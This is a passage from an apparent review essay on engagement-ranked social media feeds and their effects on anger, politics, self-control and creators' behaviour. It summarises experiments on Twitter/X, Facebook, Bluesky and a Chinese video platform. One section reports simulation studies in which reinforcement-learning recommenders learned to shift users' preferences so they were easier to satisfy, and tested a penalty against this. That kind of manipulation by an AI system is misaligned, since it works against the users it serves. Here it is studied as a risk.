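The researchers recruited 806 adults in the United States through an online crowd-working site. All said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their engagement-ranked timeline, covering the screen so they couldn't read ahead. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. This chronological timeline is a useful comparison because it reflects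 the user's own choice of accounts. If someone follows angry people, both timelines will contain angry tweets, so the ranking's effect is the difference between them.

Participants then rated the tweets in shuffled order. For each tweet, they judged what emotions the author expressed, reported what they felt, and answered whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also judged the slant and any hostility to a political out-group, and reported how the tweet made them feel about each side. The table shows the difference between the ranked and chronological timelines, in standard deviations.

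| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expresses | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader feels | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | not asked | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | not asked | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

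If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 means the average ranked tweet expresses more anger than 68 per cent of the chronological ones. A difference of 0.06 means the average ranked tweet is more welcome than about 52 per cent of them, so people liked the ranked tweets very slightly better overall. But among political tweets, the ranked ones were angrier than the chronological ones, and people wanted them less.

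The researchers had expected the ranked timeline to make readers happier and less angry, because a platform tests whether its ranking brings people back. Readers reported more happiness (0.12), but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers found the same pattern when they had GPT-4, rather than the participants, judge the content of the tweets.

Twitter's internal experiments had already shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked timeline. Together with those experiments, the audit suggests that ranking increased use considerably but barely increased satisfaction, at least as people report it. The audit covers only the top ten tweets at one moment, and rating some twenty tweets in a row is not much like scrolling. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The ranking algorithm also affects the chronological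 timeline, because people tend to follow accounts that it has shown them, and this could make the measured differences too small.

### What people say they want

In an exploratory analysis that they had not registered in advance, Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by the answers. For each person, they gave the roughly twenty rated tweets 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. The resulting timeline was happier than Twitter's and less angry, partisan and hostile.

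Most of the political improvement came from showing readers fewer tweets from their political opponents. The new timeline also had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many attacks on the opponents. It did not differ significantly from Twitter's timeline in how it made readers feel about either side. People had, in effect, asked for a more agreeable feed, and it was agreeable partly because the remaining hostility was mostly aimed at their opponents.

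A larger pool of tweets might have given a different result. Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of the twenty tweets for engagement, so the pool may have contained few civil tweets from opponents. Still, the finding counts against the idea that people are less prejudiced when they reflect than when they act on impulse. Earlier research on Facebook had suggested this was true for race and religion, where engagement ranking increased exposure to people's own group and ranking by stated preference reduced it. The audit found the opposite for political groups, perhaps because people endorse their political loyalties on reflection.

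Another weakness of stated preferences is that people can express them without giving anything up. Someone can say in a survey that they want long articles on public finance and never open one. A click at least shows that the person was willing to give up a little time. The Kleinberg model assumes that the preferences of a person's reflective self define what is valuable to them, but a person's idealised picture of themselves is not obviously a better guide than their habits.

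### Feeds compared with users' values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 Americans about their values rather than about single posts. The questionnaire was based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic values, which include tolerance, dominance and hedonism. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), a browser extension collected each participant's algorithmically ranked "For You" feed and their "Following" feed in September and October 2024. The researchers scored the posts for the values they expressed.

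Posts from followed accounts generally matched the user's values. But the more a post clashed with those values, the more likely the algorithm was to promote it. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, a first-person account of the research, the algorithm was overall most likely to promote posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and most likely to demote posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature.

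Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises the explanation as people engaging more with content they disagree with, but this is too broad. Most engagement was likes and reposts, and people engaged with many posts that shared their values. The conflict in values was in the replies, which made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions, and people often reply to object.

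Replies can matter despite being rare because the ranking gives them so much weight. Under the 2023 weights, a reply counted as much as 27 likes, so the 6.8 replies in every 100 interactions would outweigh the other 93 by about two to one if those were all likes. Nobody outside the company knows which weights it used in autumn 2024, so this only shows that the explanation is arithmetically plausible. The study was also observational. The researchers inferred the role of replies from patterns in the feeds and could not test it by removing replies from the ranking formula.

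X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, broadly accepted the diagnosis. According to 404 Media, he wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts that provoke anger to get a response. He added that the company had since made predicted replies count 15 times as much when the post comes from a friend, and that this had cut ragebait roughly tenfold. He gave no data to verify the reduction.

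The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. Epstein told 404 Media he did not know why. Democrats may object more often in replies, or X may have more right-wing content for them to object to.

How bad the mismatch is depends on how well a questionnaire about values measures what people want to read. Someone who prizes kindness may want to read about cruelty in order to oppose it, so posts they are glad to have seen would count as misaligned with their values. Epstein himself suspects that many people care about encountering a range of views, which is not among the 19 values, and he called feeds that only echo people's values "a very scary and dark reality". Still, people seem to recognise the difference when they get the choice. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants used controls to set the values they wanted to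 see, and the resulting feeds were very different from the engagement-ranked ones.

### How much use reflects a lack of self-control

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) let people act on their long-term wishes instead of relying on survey answers. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. An app on each phone recorded the time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

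Randomly chosen participants could set daily time limits that took effect the next day. Once a limit ran out, the app was blocked, and in most cases the user couldn't immediately override the block. Setting limits was optional and earned participants nothing, but 78 per cent set limits low enough to restrict their use and still had them in place in the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they wanted all the time they spent on the apps.

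In a separate random draw, some participants earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. This persistence is evidence of habit, since using less made people want less later.

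The study's best-known estimate, that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day, comes from an economic model that combines these results. It is more than double the measured 22-minute reduction from the limits because the model adds the long-run effect of habit, in which overuse on one day increases demand the next. The estimate depends on assumptions, including how fast habits fade, although most of the alternatives the researchers tried gave larger effects.

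The participants had chosen to join a study of phone use early in the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their ideal use. Simply offering the limit feature would probably have had a smaller effect. A bigger limitation for judging engagement ranking is that the experiment never changed anyone's feed. Some of the excess use would surely remain with a chronological timeline, and time in a web browser may involve no feed at all.

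Participants without limits or payments repeatedly underestimated their future use, though only by about 4 per cent. This bears directly on the Kleinberg model, in which users correctly predict whether a visit will be worth it and stay away when it won't be. People who underestimate their use could keep opening an app for a while after it stops being worth it.

### Legal findings on addictive design

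Thousands of lawsuits allege that social media companies deliberately designed their platforms to be addictive. In March 2026, the decision in one of them, K.G.M. v. Meta, held Meta and Google liable for doing so, according to the policy brief *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026). The claim remains an allegation in the undecided cases.

The court that found two companies liable for addictive design ruled on what those companies did, and did not estimate how much of the average person's use is compulsive. Allcott and colleagues measured a shortfall in self-control experimentally, without asking what any company intended. Neither the ruling nor the estimate is a medical diagnosis. The DSM-5, the main American manual of mental disorders, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but has no entry for social media. Economists use "addiction" for any combination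 of habit formation and self-control problems, so the term can apply to people no clinician would treat.

### Use that people would keep

Participants also varied widely around the 31 per cent average. By the same model, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. When Allcott and colleagues asked about phone use as a whole, about 42 per cent wanted no change, while about 40 per cent wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. A ranking system tuned to average engagement treats these groups alike, although an extra half-hour may please some people and set back others who are trying to cut down.

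The group paid to use less scored slightly higher on a well-being index (by 0.09 standard deviations), mostly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly, though the interventions lasted only weeks.

Much of the extra engagement that ranking produces may come from posts people value. In a randomised experiment on X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that switching people to the algorithmic feed increased their engagement and shifted some of their political opinions. Part of the increase in engagement could come from posts that make people want to keep scrolling, and part from posts they would have been sorry to miss. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American users about $20.3 billion a year. Estimates of the total benefit to users of a single platform range from $50 billion to more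 than $300 billion a year. On those figures, social media is well worth having for its users as a group, though they would benefit somewhat more if they used it less.

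## Do engagement-ranked feeds change what people see and think about politics?

Engagement ranking can fill a feed with political posts that people would rather not read. It might also change their beliefs or how they feel about people who vote differently. Experiments that randomly assigned users to different feeds seem to have produced conflicting results. On Facebook and Instagram, a chronological feed had no detectable effect on political attitudes. On X, the algorithmic feed moved some opinions to the right but did not make users more hostile to the other party. Another experiment on X changed users' hostility to the other party in about a week.

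Part of the explanation is that opinions about policy can change without any change in *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other. Someone can come to favour stricter immigration rules without thinking any worse of Democrats. Researchers often measure warmth towards each party with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

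### Removing the ranking on Facebook and Instagram

In a three-month study during the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to show some Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first, while others kept the default algorithm (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). About 40,000 people volunteered after seeing invitations in their feeds, according to *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023).

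People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active there. On both, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

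The collaboration with Meta also tested narrower changes. Showing people less content from politically like-minded sources did not change their attitudes, and neither did showing them fewer reshared posts, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

A chronological feed changes so much at once that its political effects are hard to separate. Less incivility might make people warmer towards their opponents while more untrustworthy content makes them colder, and the two effects could cancel out in the average. The participants were also volunteers on one company's platforms, during a presidential campaign they could follow elsewhere.

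The experiment also changed only the participants' own feeds. As Milli and colleagues point out, it could not measure how ranking affects politics by changing what people post. The chronological group still read posts by people writing for an engagement-ranked audience.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Guess and colleagues took an algorithm away from people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues could also test the effect of adding one, because X let users choose between an algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023, without X's involvement. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 76 per cent had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24 per cent the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds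 and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

The first three columns of figures in the table compare people who stayed on the chronological feed with people who switched from it to the algorithmic one. The last column shows the effect of switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Difference (points) | Effect of switching it off (points) |
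|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences from switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of those from switching it off are. Switching it on moved an index combining all the questions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations to the right. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the exact middle to the right of about 55 per cent of people. Partisanship and affective polarisation did not change, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a change of more than about 0.04 standard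 deviations.

The part of the experiment that switched the ranked feed off could easily have detected a leftward shift of 0.12 standard deviations, because it had 3,759 participants, compared with 1,206 in the other part, and a small margin of error. Its estimate for the combined index was 0.017 standard deviations, slightly to the right if anything.

The result for switching on is less certain because it comes from the smaller group, whose members had chosen to leave X's default. They were slightly older than the other participants, more likely to have a college education, and more likely to use X for hard news. Reweighting the sample to match the other group on such characteristics did not change the findings, but the researchers could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. The effect also seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats'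 views were largely unchanged, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. All of the results come from one platform over one summer, and X could have changed its algorithm during the study without the researchers knowing.

### Why switching off might not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm has a lasting effect because it changes which accounts people follow. The algorithmic feed includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, and some users start following those accounts. These users still see posts from those accounts in their chronological feed if they later turn the algorithm off.

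The researchers used a browser extension to save the first 100 posts from the algorithmic and chronological feeds of several hundred participants. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also had more posts from political activists (27.3 per cent against 21.5) and far fewer from news organisations (11.3 per cent against 26.7). People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Switching the algorithm off had no such effect on whom people followed.

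The X and Meta results could be compatible. Guess and colleagues' Meta experiment tested people who had already been using an algorithmic feed, so it corresponds to the half of the X experiment in which people switched the algorithm off. Neither the Meta experiment nor that half of the X experiment found a change in attitudes. The two studies conflict only if turning an algorithm off reverses the effects of turning it on.

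A 2018 experiment that Gauthier and colleagues cite gives some outside support for the mechanism. When people deactivated Facebook, political polarisation fell. Unlike a chronological feed, deactivation cuts people off from the accounts they follow, but it also changes how they spend their time and where they get their news.

The researchers did not randomly assign the new follows, so the order of events is uncertain. People might have followed conservative activists because their views had already moved to the right. Opinions might also last without followed accounts to reinforce them. A study that switched the algorithm off and also reset people's lists of followed accounts could help separate these explanations. Guess and colleagues did not test what happens when people first start using a ranked feed on Facebook, so the asymmetry might be specific to X.

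### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the position of one kind of post rather than replacing the whole ranking. The study later appeared in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). Its 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser during the summer of the 2024 election campaign.

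A browser extension intercepted each participant's "For You" feed before it appeared. A language model then checked every political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed at the start.

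After three days without changes, the extension altered the treatment groups' feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 participants, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and the treatment group saw 91 per cent fewer of them than the control group. In a parallel experiment, with 529 participants, it inserted hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23 per cent. Each experiment had its own control group with an unaltered ranking.

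| Outcome, compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed afterwards (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed (0–100) | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked in the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Rate of liking posts (percentage points) | −0.8, not significant | +1.0, not significant |
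| Rate of reposting (percentage points) | −0.3, not significant | +0.6, not significant |

Warmth changed by about the same amount for both parties. A two-degree shift is similar to the change in warmth across the American population over about three years, according to Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025). The study did not measure how long the change lasts, since the final survey came the day after the experiment ended. The effects on anger and sadness had already disappeared by then.

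The estimates are also imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase in warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be almost zero or about twice the estimate. Removing nearly all hostile posts had about the same size of effect as adding roughly a quarter more. If every such post did equal damage, removing them should have had the larger effect, but the intervals are too wide to tell whether it did.

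Accounts of the effect on engagement differ. The 2024 version of the paper reported no significant change in likes, reposts, replies or time spent, though engagement tended to be lower when there were fewer hostile posts. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covered the published version, people whose feeds had fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. Both accounts are consistent with a small loss of engagement.

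Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) ran a longer experiment, reported in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. For six weeks, they hid toxic content from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Those users also spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. A platform that optimises for engagement therefore has some reason to keep hostile content, even if its users would be calmer without it.

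Two computer scientists quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* disagree about how the new work fits with the Meta results. Daniel Gayo Avello described it as a direct challenge to Guess and colleagues. Walter Quattrociocchi thought it helped to reconcile the evidence, because experiments that adjust the ideological mix often have little effect, while this one targeted animosity. Quattrociocchi's reading fits better, because Guess and colleagues never tested a feed with nearly all the partisan hostility removed, and a chronological feed may leave much of it in.

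Piccardi's study also included only people who agreed to install the extension for $20 and in whose feeds at least 5 per cent of posts were about politics or social issues. The effect would probably be smaller on people who rarely see political posts. As in the Meta study, everyone else on the platform kept their usual feed, so the results don't show how people would post if X ranked hostile content lower for everyone.

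### Recommendations on YouTube

The usual worry about YouTube is that its recommendations gradually lead viewers to extreme videos. A viewing history alone can't show whether this happens, because people also reach videos through searches, subscriptions and links from other sites. An audit can separate the algorithm's effect from the viewer's choices by giving an automated account a real person's viewing history and having it follow only the recommendations. If the person then watches more extreme videos than the automated account does, the recommendations alone don't explain what the person watched.

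Gauthier and colleagues report that earlier studies of YouTube's algorithm found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see mostly views they already share. Varied recommendations can still include extreme videos, however. Audits that rely on automated accounts can measure what YouTube recommends but not whether the recommendations persuade anyone, because the accounts have no opinions to change.

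### How much is due to the engagement objective?

Comparing an algorithmic feed with a chronological one does not isolate the effect of training on engagement. The algorithm also adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, limits how often one author appears, and applies any rules the platform has added about news, links or prohibited content. Any of these could change the political content of a feed.

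Engagement clearly affects what X shows. The median post that Gauthier and colleagues collected had 933 likes in the algorithmic feed and 40 in the chronological one. The cause of the conservative tilt is harder to identify. Conservative posts may attract more of the reactions that X rewards, or the company may have favoured them in some other way. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. But Elon Musk's ownership can't be the whole explanation, because earlier research they cite shows that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content long before he bought the company.

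The Meta results also suggest that engagement ranking does not consistently increase or decrease the amount of political content people see. The algorithmic feed contained more political content than the chronological one on X, but less on Facebook and Instagram. All three platforms rank heavily by predicted engagement, so the difference must depend on something else, such as who uses the platform, which reactions count most or what other rules apply.

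The evidence that engagement ranking makes feeds more hostile is stronger than the evidence that it tilts them towards one political side. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues found more anger and more attacks on political opponents in the ranked timeline, and Facebook's algorithmic feed contained more incivility than the chronological one. Piccardi and colleagues showed that seeing more hostile posts makes people colder towards the other party. They also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Ranking by engagement could therefore increase hostility on X mainly by showing more political posts.

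In an experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, researchers built the rankings themselves, so no platform owner's preferences or hidden rules could account for differences between the feeds. They assigned 2,000 users to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified" feed that limited the influence of the most extreme users. According to MediaCat's *Study: Taking the megaphone away from social-media loudmouths*, the engagement-based feed amplified political, moral and emotional posts. The diversified feed reduced exposure to toxic and morally outraged posts compared with the engagement-based one, as Northwestern University (2026) reported, and gave users a more accurate sense of how acceptable others found toxic posts. After the election, its users also said they enjoyed Bluesky more. A ranking built for an experiment may still behave differently from one that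 a company has tuned for years.

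## How do creators and users adapt to engagement ranking?

A platform usually tests new ranking weights on a small share of its users. Creators have little reason to respond to the test, because it barely changes the size of their audience. If the platform extends the weights to everyone, creators can see which posts now reach more people and make more of them, so the weights end up ranking different posts from the ones in the test. Users change too, because what a feed shows them affects what they know, whom they follow and what they will click next.

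### A model of creators' choices

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for a platform's recommendations. Each creator decides how much effort to put into quality, which users like, and how much to rely on gimmicks such as sensational wording, which users dislike. Both raise engagement, but gimmicks do so with less effort. The platform shows each user the most engaging post that the user would still choose to read. The model combines causal and adversarial Goodhart, because gimmicks raise the proxy without serving the goal and creators use them on purpose.

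Suppose two creators compete for users with the same tastes. A post made with no effort is worth 1 to a user. Each unit of quality adds 1 to that value and each unit of gimmickry subtracts 1, while both add 1 to engagement. Quality costs the creator 1 per unit, gimmickry is free, and a creator earns 1 if the platform shows the post. The table gives averages for the post the user sees at equilibrium, when neither creator could gain by changing strategy alone.

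| Ranking rule | Quality | Gimmicks | Engagement | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, gimmicks free | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| By engagement, gimmicks half the price of quality | 0.14 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When gimmicks take no effort to add, each creator adds them until the post is only just worth reading, because a creator who stopped earlier would lose to a rival who didn't. Users therefore gain nothing. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if users have identical tastes and get some value from a post made without effort, random recommendations are always better for them than engagement ranking, even though creators would then make no effort.

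The second row shows that quality falls when gimmicks take more effort, because creators still need them to compete and have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, so that creators needn't work out how to game them. In this example, though, when gimmicks take no effort, they cancel out the extra quality, and users are slightly worse off than when gimmicks take some effort.

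Ranking by engagement at least produces the most engagement when users are identical, but it may not when they differ in how much gimmickry they tolerate. Suppose half of users won't read a post with any gimmicks, while for the other half each unit of gimmickry reduces a post's value by 2 units. As before, gimmicks are free to add. A creator can make a plain post that anyone would read, or a gimmicky one that only the tolerant half would read but that outranks plain posts in their feeds. In equilibrium, each creator makes each kind half the time.

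This lowers engagement in two ways. First, creators invest less, because a gimmicky post can win only half the audience and a plain post loses the tolerant half whenever the rival's post is gimmicky. Quality never rises above 0.5, compared with a maximum of 1 under quality ranking. Second, both creators make gimmicky posts a quarter of the time, which leaves intolerant users with nothing they want to read. Engagement averages 0.41 per user, compared with 0.67 if the platform ranks by quality. Engagement ranking does worse here only because creators respond to it. For any fixed set of posts, it would produce at least as much engagement as any other rule.

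Platforms can't simply switch to the better rule, because they can't observe quality directly. In the model, users can judge a post before they read it, so the model leaves out deception, which is how clickbait usually works. When users vary in their tolerance, engagement ranking sometimes leaves them better off than random recommendations do.

The model also predicts that higher-quality posts will contain more gimmicks, because a gimmicky post needs quality to be worth reading. Immorlica and colleagues tested this on tweets from Milli and colleagues' Twitter audit, measuring gimmickry by the author's anger and quality by the number of likes. The two had a weak positive correlation (0.13 in the engagement-ranked timelines). But likes are a form of engagement, so the result may only mean that angry tweets attract likes.

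### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's 2018 change is the best-documented case of creators responding to new weights. That January, Mark Zuckerberg changed the goal of the company's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (Mosseri, 2018) described the aim as more connection with people and less "consuming media in isolation". According to KEYT, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and used the answers to adjust how much each relationship counted.

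Much of what outsiders know about the results comes from internal documents that the Wall Street Journal obtained. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that Facebook measured success with a points system. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment, a message or a reshare with text earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Reactions had already counted five times as much as likes since 2017, according to *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merril and Oremus, 2021).

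Posts that start arguments earn a lot of points under this system. In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are ...". It had drawn 16,000 comments and 13,000 shares, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes, before the multipliers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content, while their posts about self-care and animals struggled to find an audience.

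Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. Facebook's data scientists concluded in internal memos that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

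The change worked by some of the company's own measures. People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed, the number of daily users mostly improved, and users found content from close connections more meaningful. In repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, however, many users said the quality of their feeds had got worse.

The documents also describe a remedy that employees proposed. Part of the algorithm boosted posts that it predicted would draw comments and shares further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, removing this boost for civic and health topics reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook removed it for those topics in the spring of 2020. When employees proposed extending the change, according to a memo by the team's leader, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if it meant a "material tradeoff"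 with the interactions metric, which the company had introduced to improve people's experience. In 2021 Facebook began expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

Facebook disputed the Journal's account. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the newspaper of "deliberate mischaracterizations" in its series and of attributing false motives to the company's leaders and staff. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that a dedicated team works to limit the damage. A spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true of the United States, but the memos' narrower claim is that publishers and parties changed what they posted.

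The evidence for this narrower claim is mostly testimony. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and parties and publishers had reasons to blame Facebook, which had cut many publishers' traffic. There was no comparison group of parties facing the old weights. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that outside researchers found a shift in engagement towards Republican groups in late 2018 but said they could not establish its cause without access to the algorithm. Still, Facebook also received similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and its own data scientists, who could see the ranking data, took them seriously.

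### How feedback changes what people post

Ordinary users also respond to engagement, even without a strategy or any knowledge of ranking weights. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks*, analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. When someone's outraged tweets drew more likes and shares than usual, that person was more likely to express outrage later. Two experiments with 240 people in total supported a causal interpretation, though choosing posts in a laboratory task differs greatly from posting under one's own name. People also copied the tone of those around them. In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, likes and shares had less effect on later outrage.

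*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, run on Twitter with about 4.9 million users. For two weeks in September 2021, Twitter multiplied the relevance scores of a randomly chosen third of them by 16, so that more people saw their tweets. The boosted users didn't know this and could see only the extra engagement. They received an average of 724 likes, retweets and replies, compared with 269 in the control group. The median was 8 in both groups, so most of the increase went to a small number of accounts.

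Over the following two weeks, boosted users spent about 1 per cent more time on Twitter. Extra engagement also led people to write more tweets and like more of other people's. Most barely responded, but the most responsive 1 per cent each spent over two minutes longer on the site for every additional like, retweet or reply, about 19 times the median user's increase. These people tended to have more followers and older accounts but to use Twitter less regularly.

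The average response is less certain. Dividing the extra time by the extra engagement gives 0.8 seconds for each additional like, retweet or reply. Mummalaneni and colleagues prefer a method that allows for differences between users, which gives 8.4 seconds. Boosted users may also have gained followers, and the researchers could not completely rule out that this contributed to the effect.

The experiment measured how much people posted, not what they said, but it suggests that a ranking formula could change a platform's tone without any individual becoming angrier. If the formula brings more engagement to people who post angrily, and some of them post more as a result, the number of angry posts grows.

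### Users who become easier to please

A recommender that predicts the next click may change what a user likes, but only by accident, because its objective doesn't count later clicks. A recommender that plans many steps ahead can get more clicks overall by showing less appealing items now if that leads to enough clicks later.

Suppose a user with broad interests clicks on half of the items in a varied feed but only 30 per cent of videos about one conspiracy theory. After seeing ten of these videos, the user becomes absorbed in the subject and clicks on 80 per cent of them. A recommender that considers one item at a time will never show these videos, but one that maximises total clicks will start showing them if it plans at least 17 items ahead. Over 100 items, the conspiracy videos would produce an expected 75 clicks, compared with 50 from the varied feed. The recommender would therefore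 narrow the user's interests to increase total clicks, even if no one programmed it to narrow them.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) explored this incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained recommenders by reinforcement learning, which can optimise total reward over many recommendations, and found that the systems moved users' preferences towards ones that were easier to satisfy. They then penalised shifts outside a range they defined as safe, such as one based on how preferences would have drifted without the system's interference. With this penalty, the recommenders avoided the manipulative behaviour and still generated engagement.

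These experiments were simulations in which the researchers wrote the rules for how users' tastes changed. They show that a planning recommender will exploit malleable preferences, but not how malleable real people's preferences are. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes reinforcement-learning recommenders as still largely experimental and not yet widely used. A company could create a weaker version of the same incentive without reinforcement learning, by trying several sets of weights and keeping whichever brings users back most often over several months. That procedure would favour weights that change people's tastes in profitable ways, whether or not anyone at the company noticed.

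Evidence from deployed systems is mostly about behaviour, which can change without any change in people's tastes. For example, after people turned on X's algorithm, there was a lasting change in whom they followed, but this doesn't show that X planned the change or that people's tastes had become easier to satisfy.

### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a live recommender that seems to have learned from an attempt to reduce its use. A Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users asked 28 celebrities to record brief, friendly videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10 per cent of users. The boost ended for each user once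 a reminder had appeared in their feed.

The researchers compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher in the treatment group, and total use was 2.18 per cent higher. The increase in total use lasted about six weeks after the campaign, while late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week. Users who never opened the app at night showed no effect, and neither did live-stream viewing, which the boost did not apply to.

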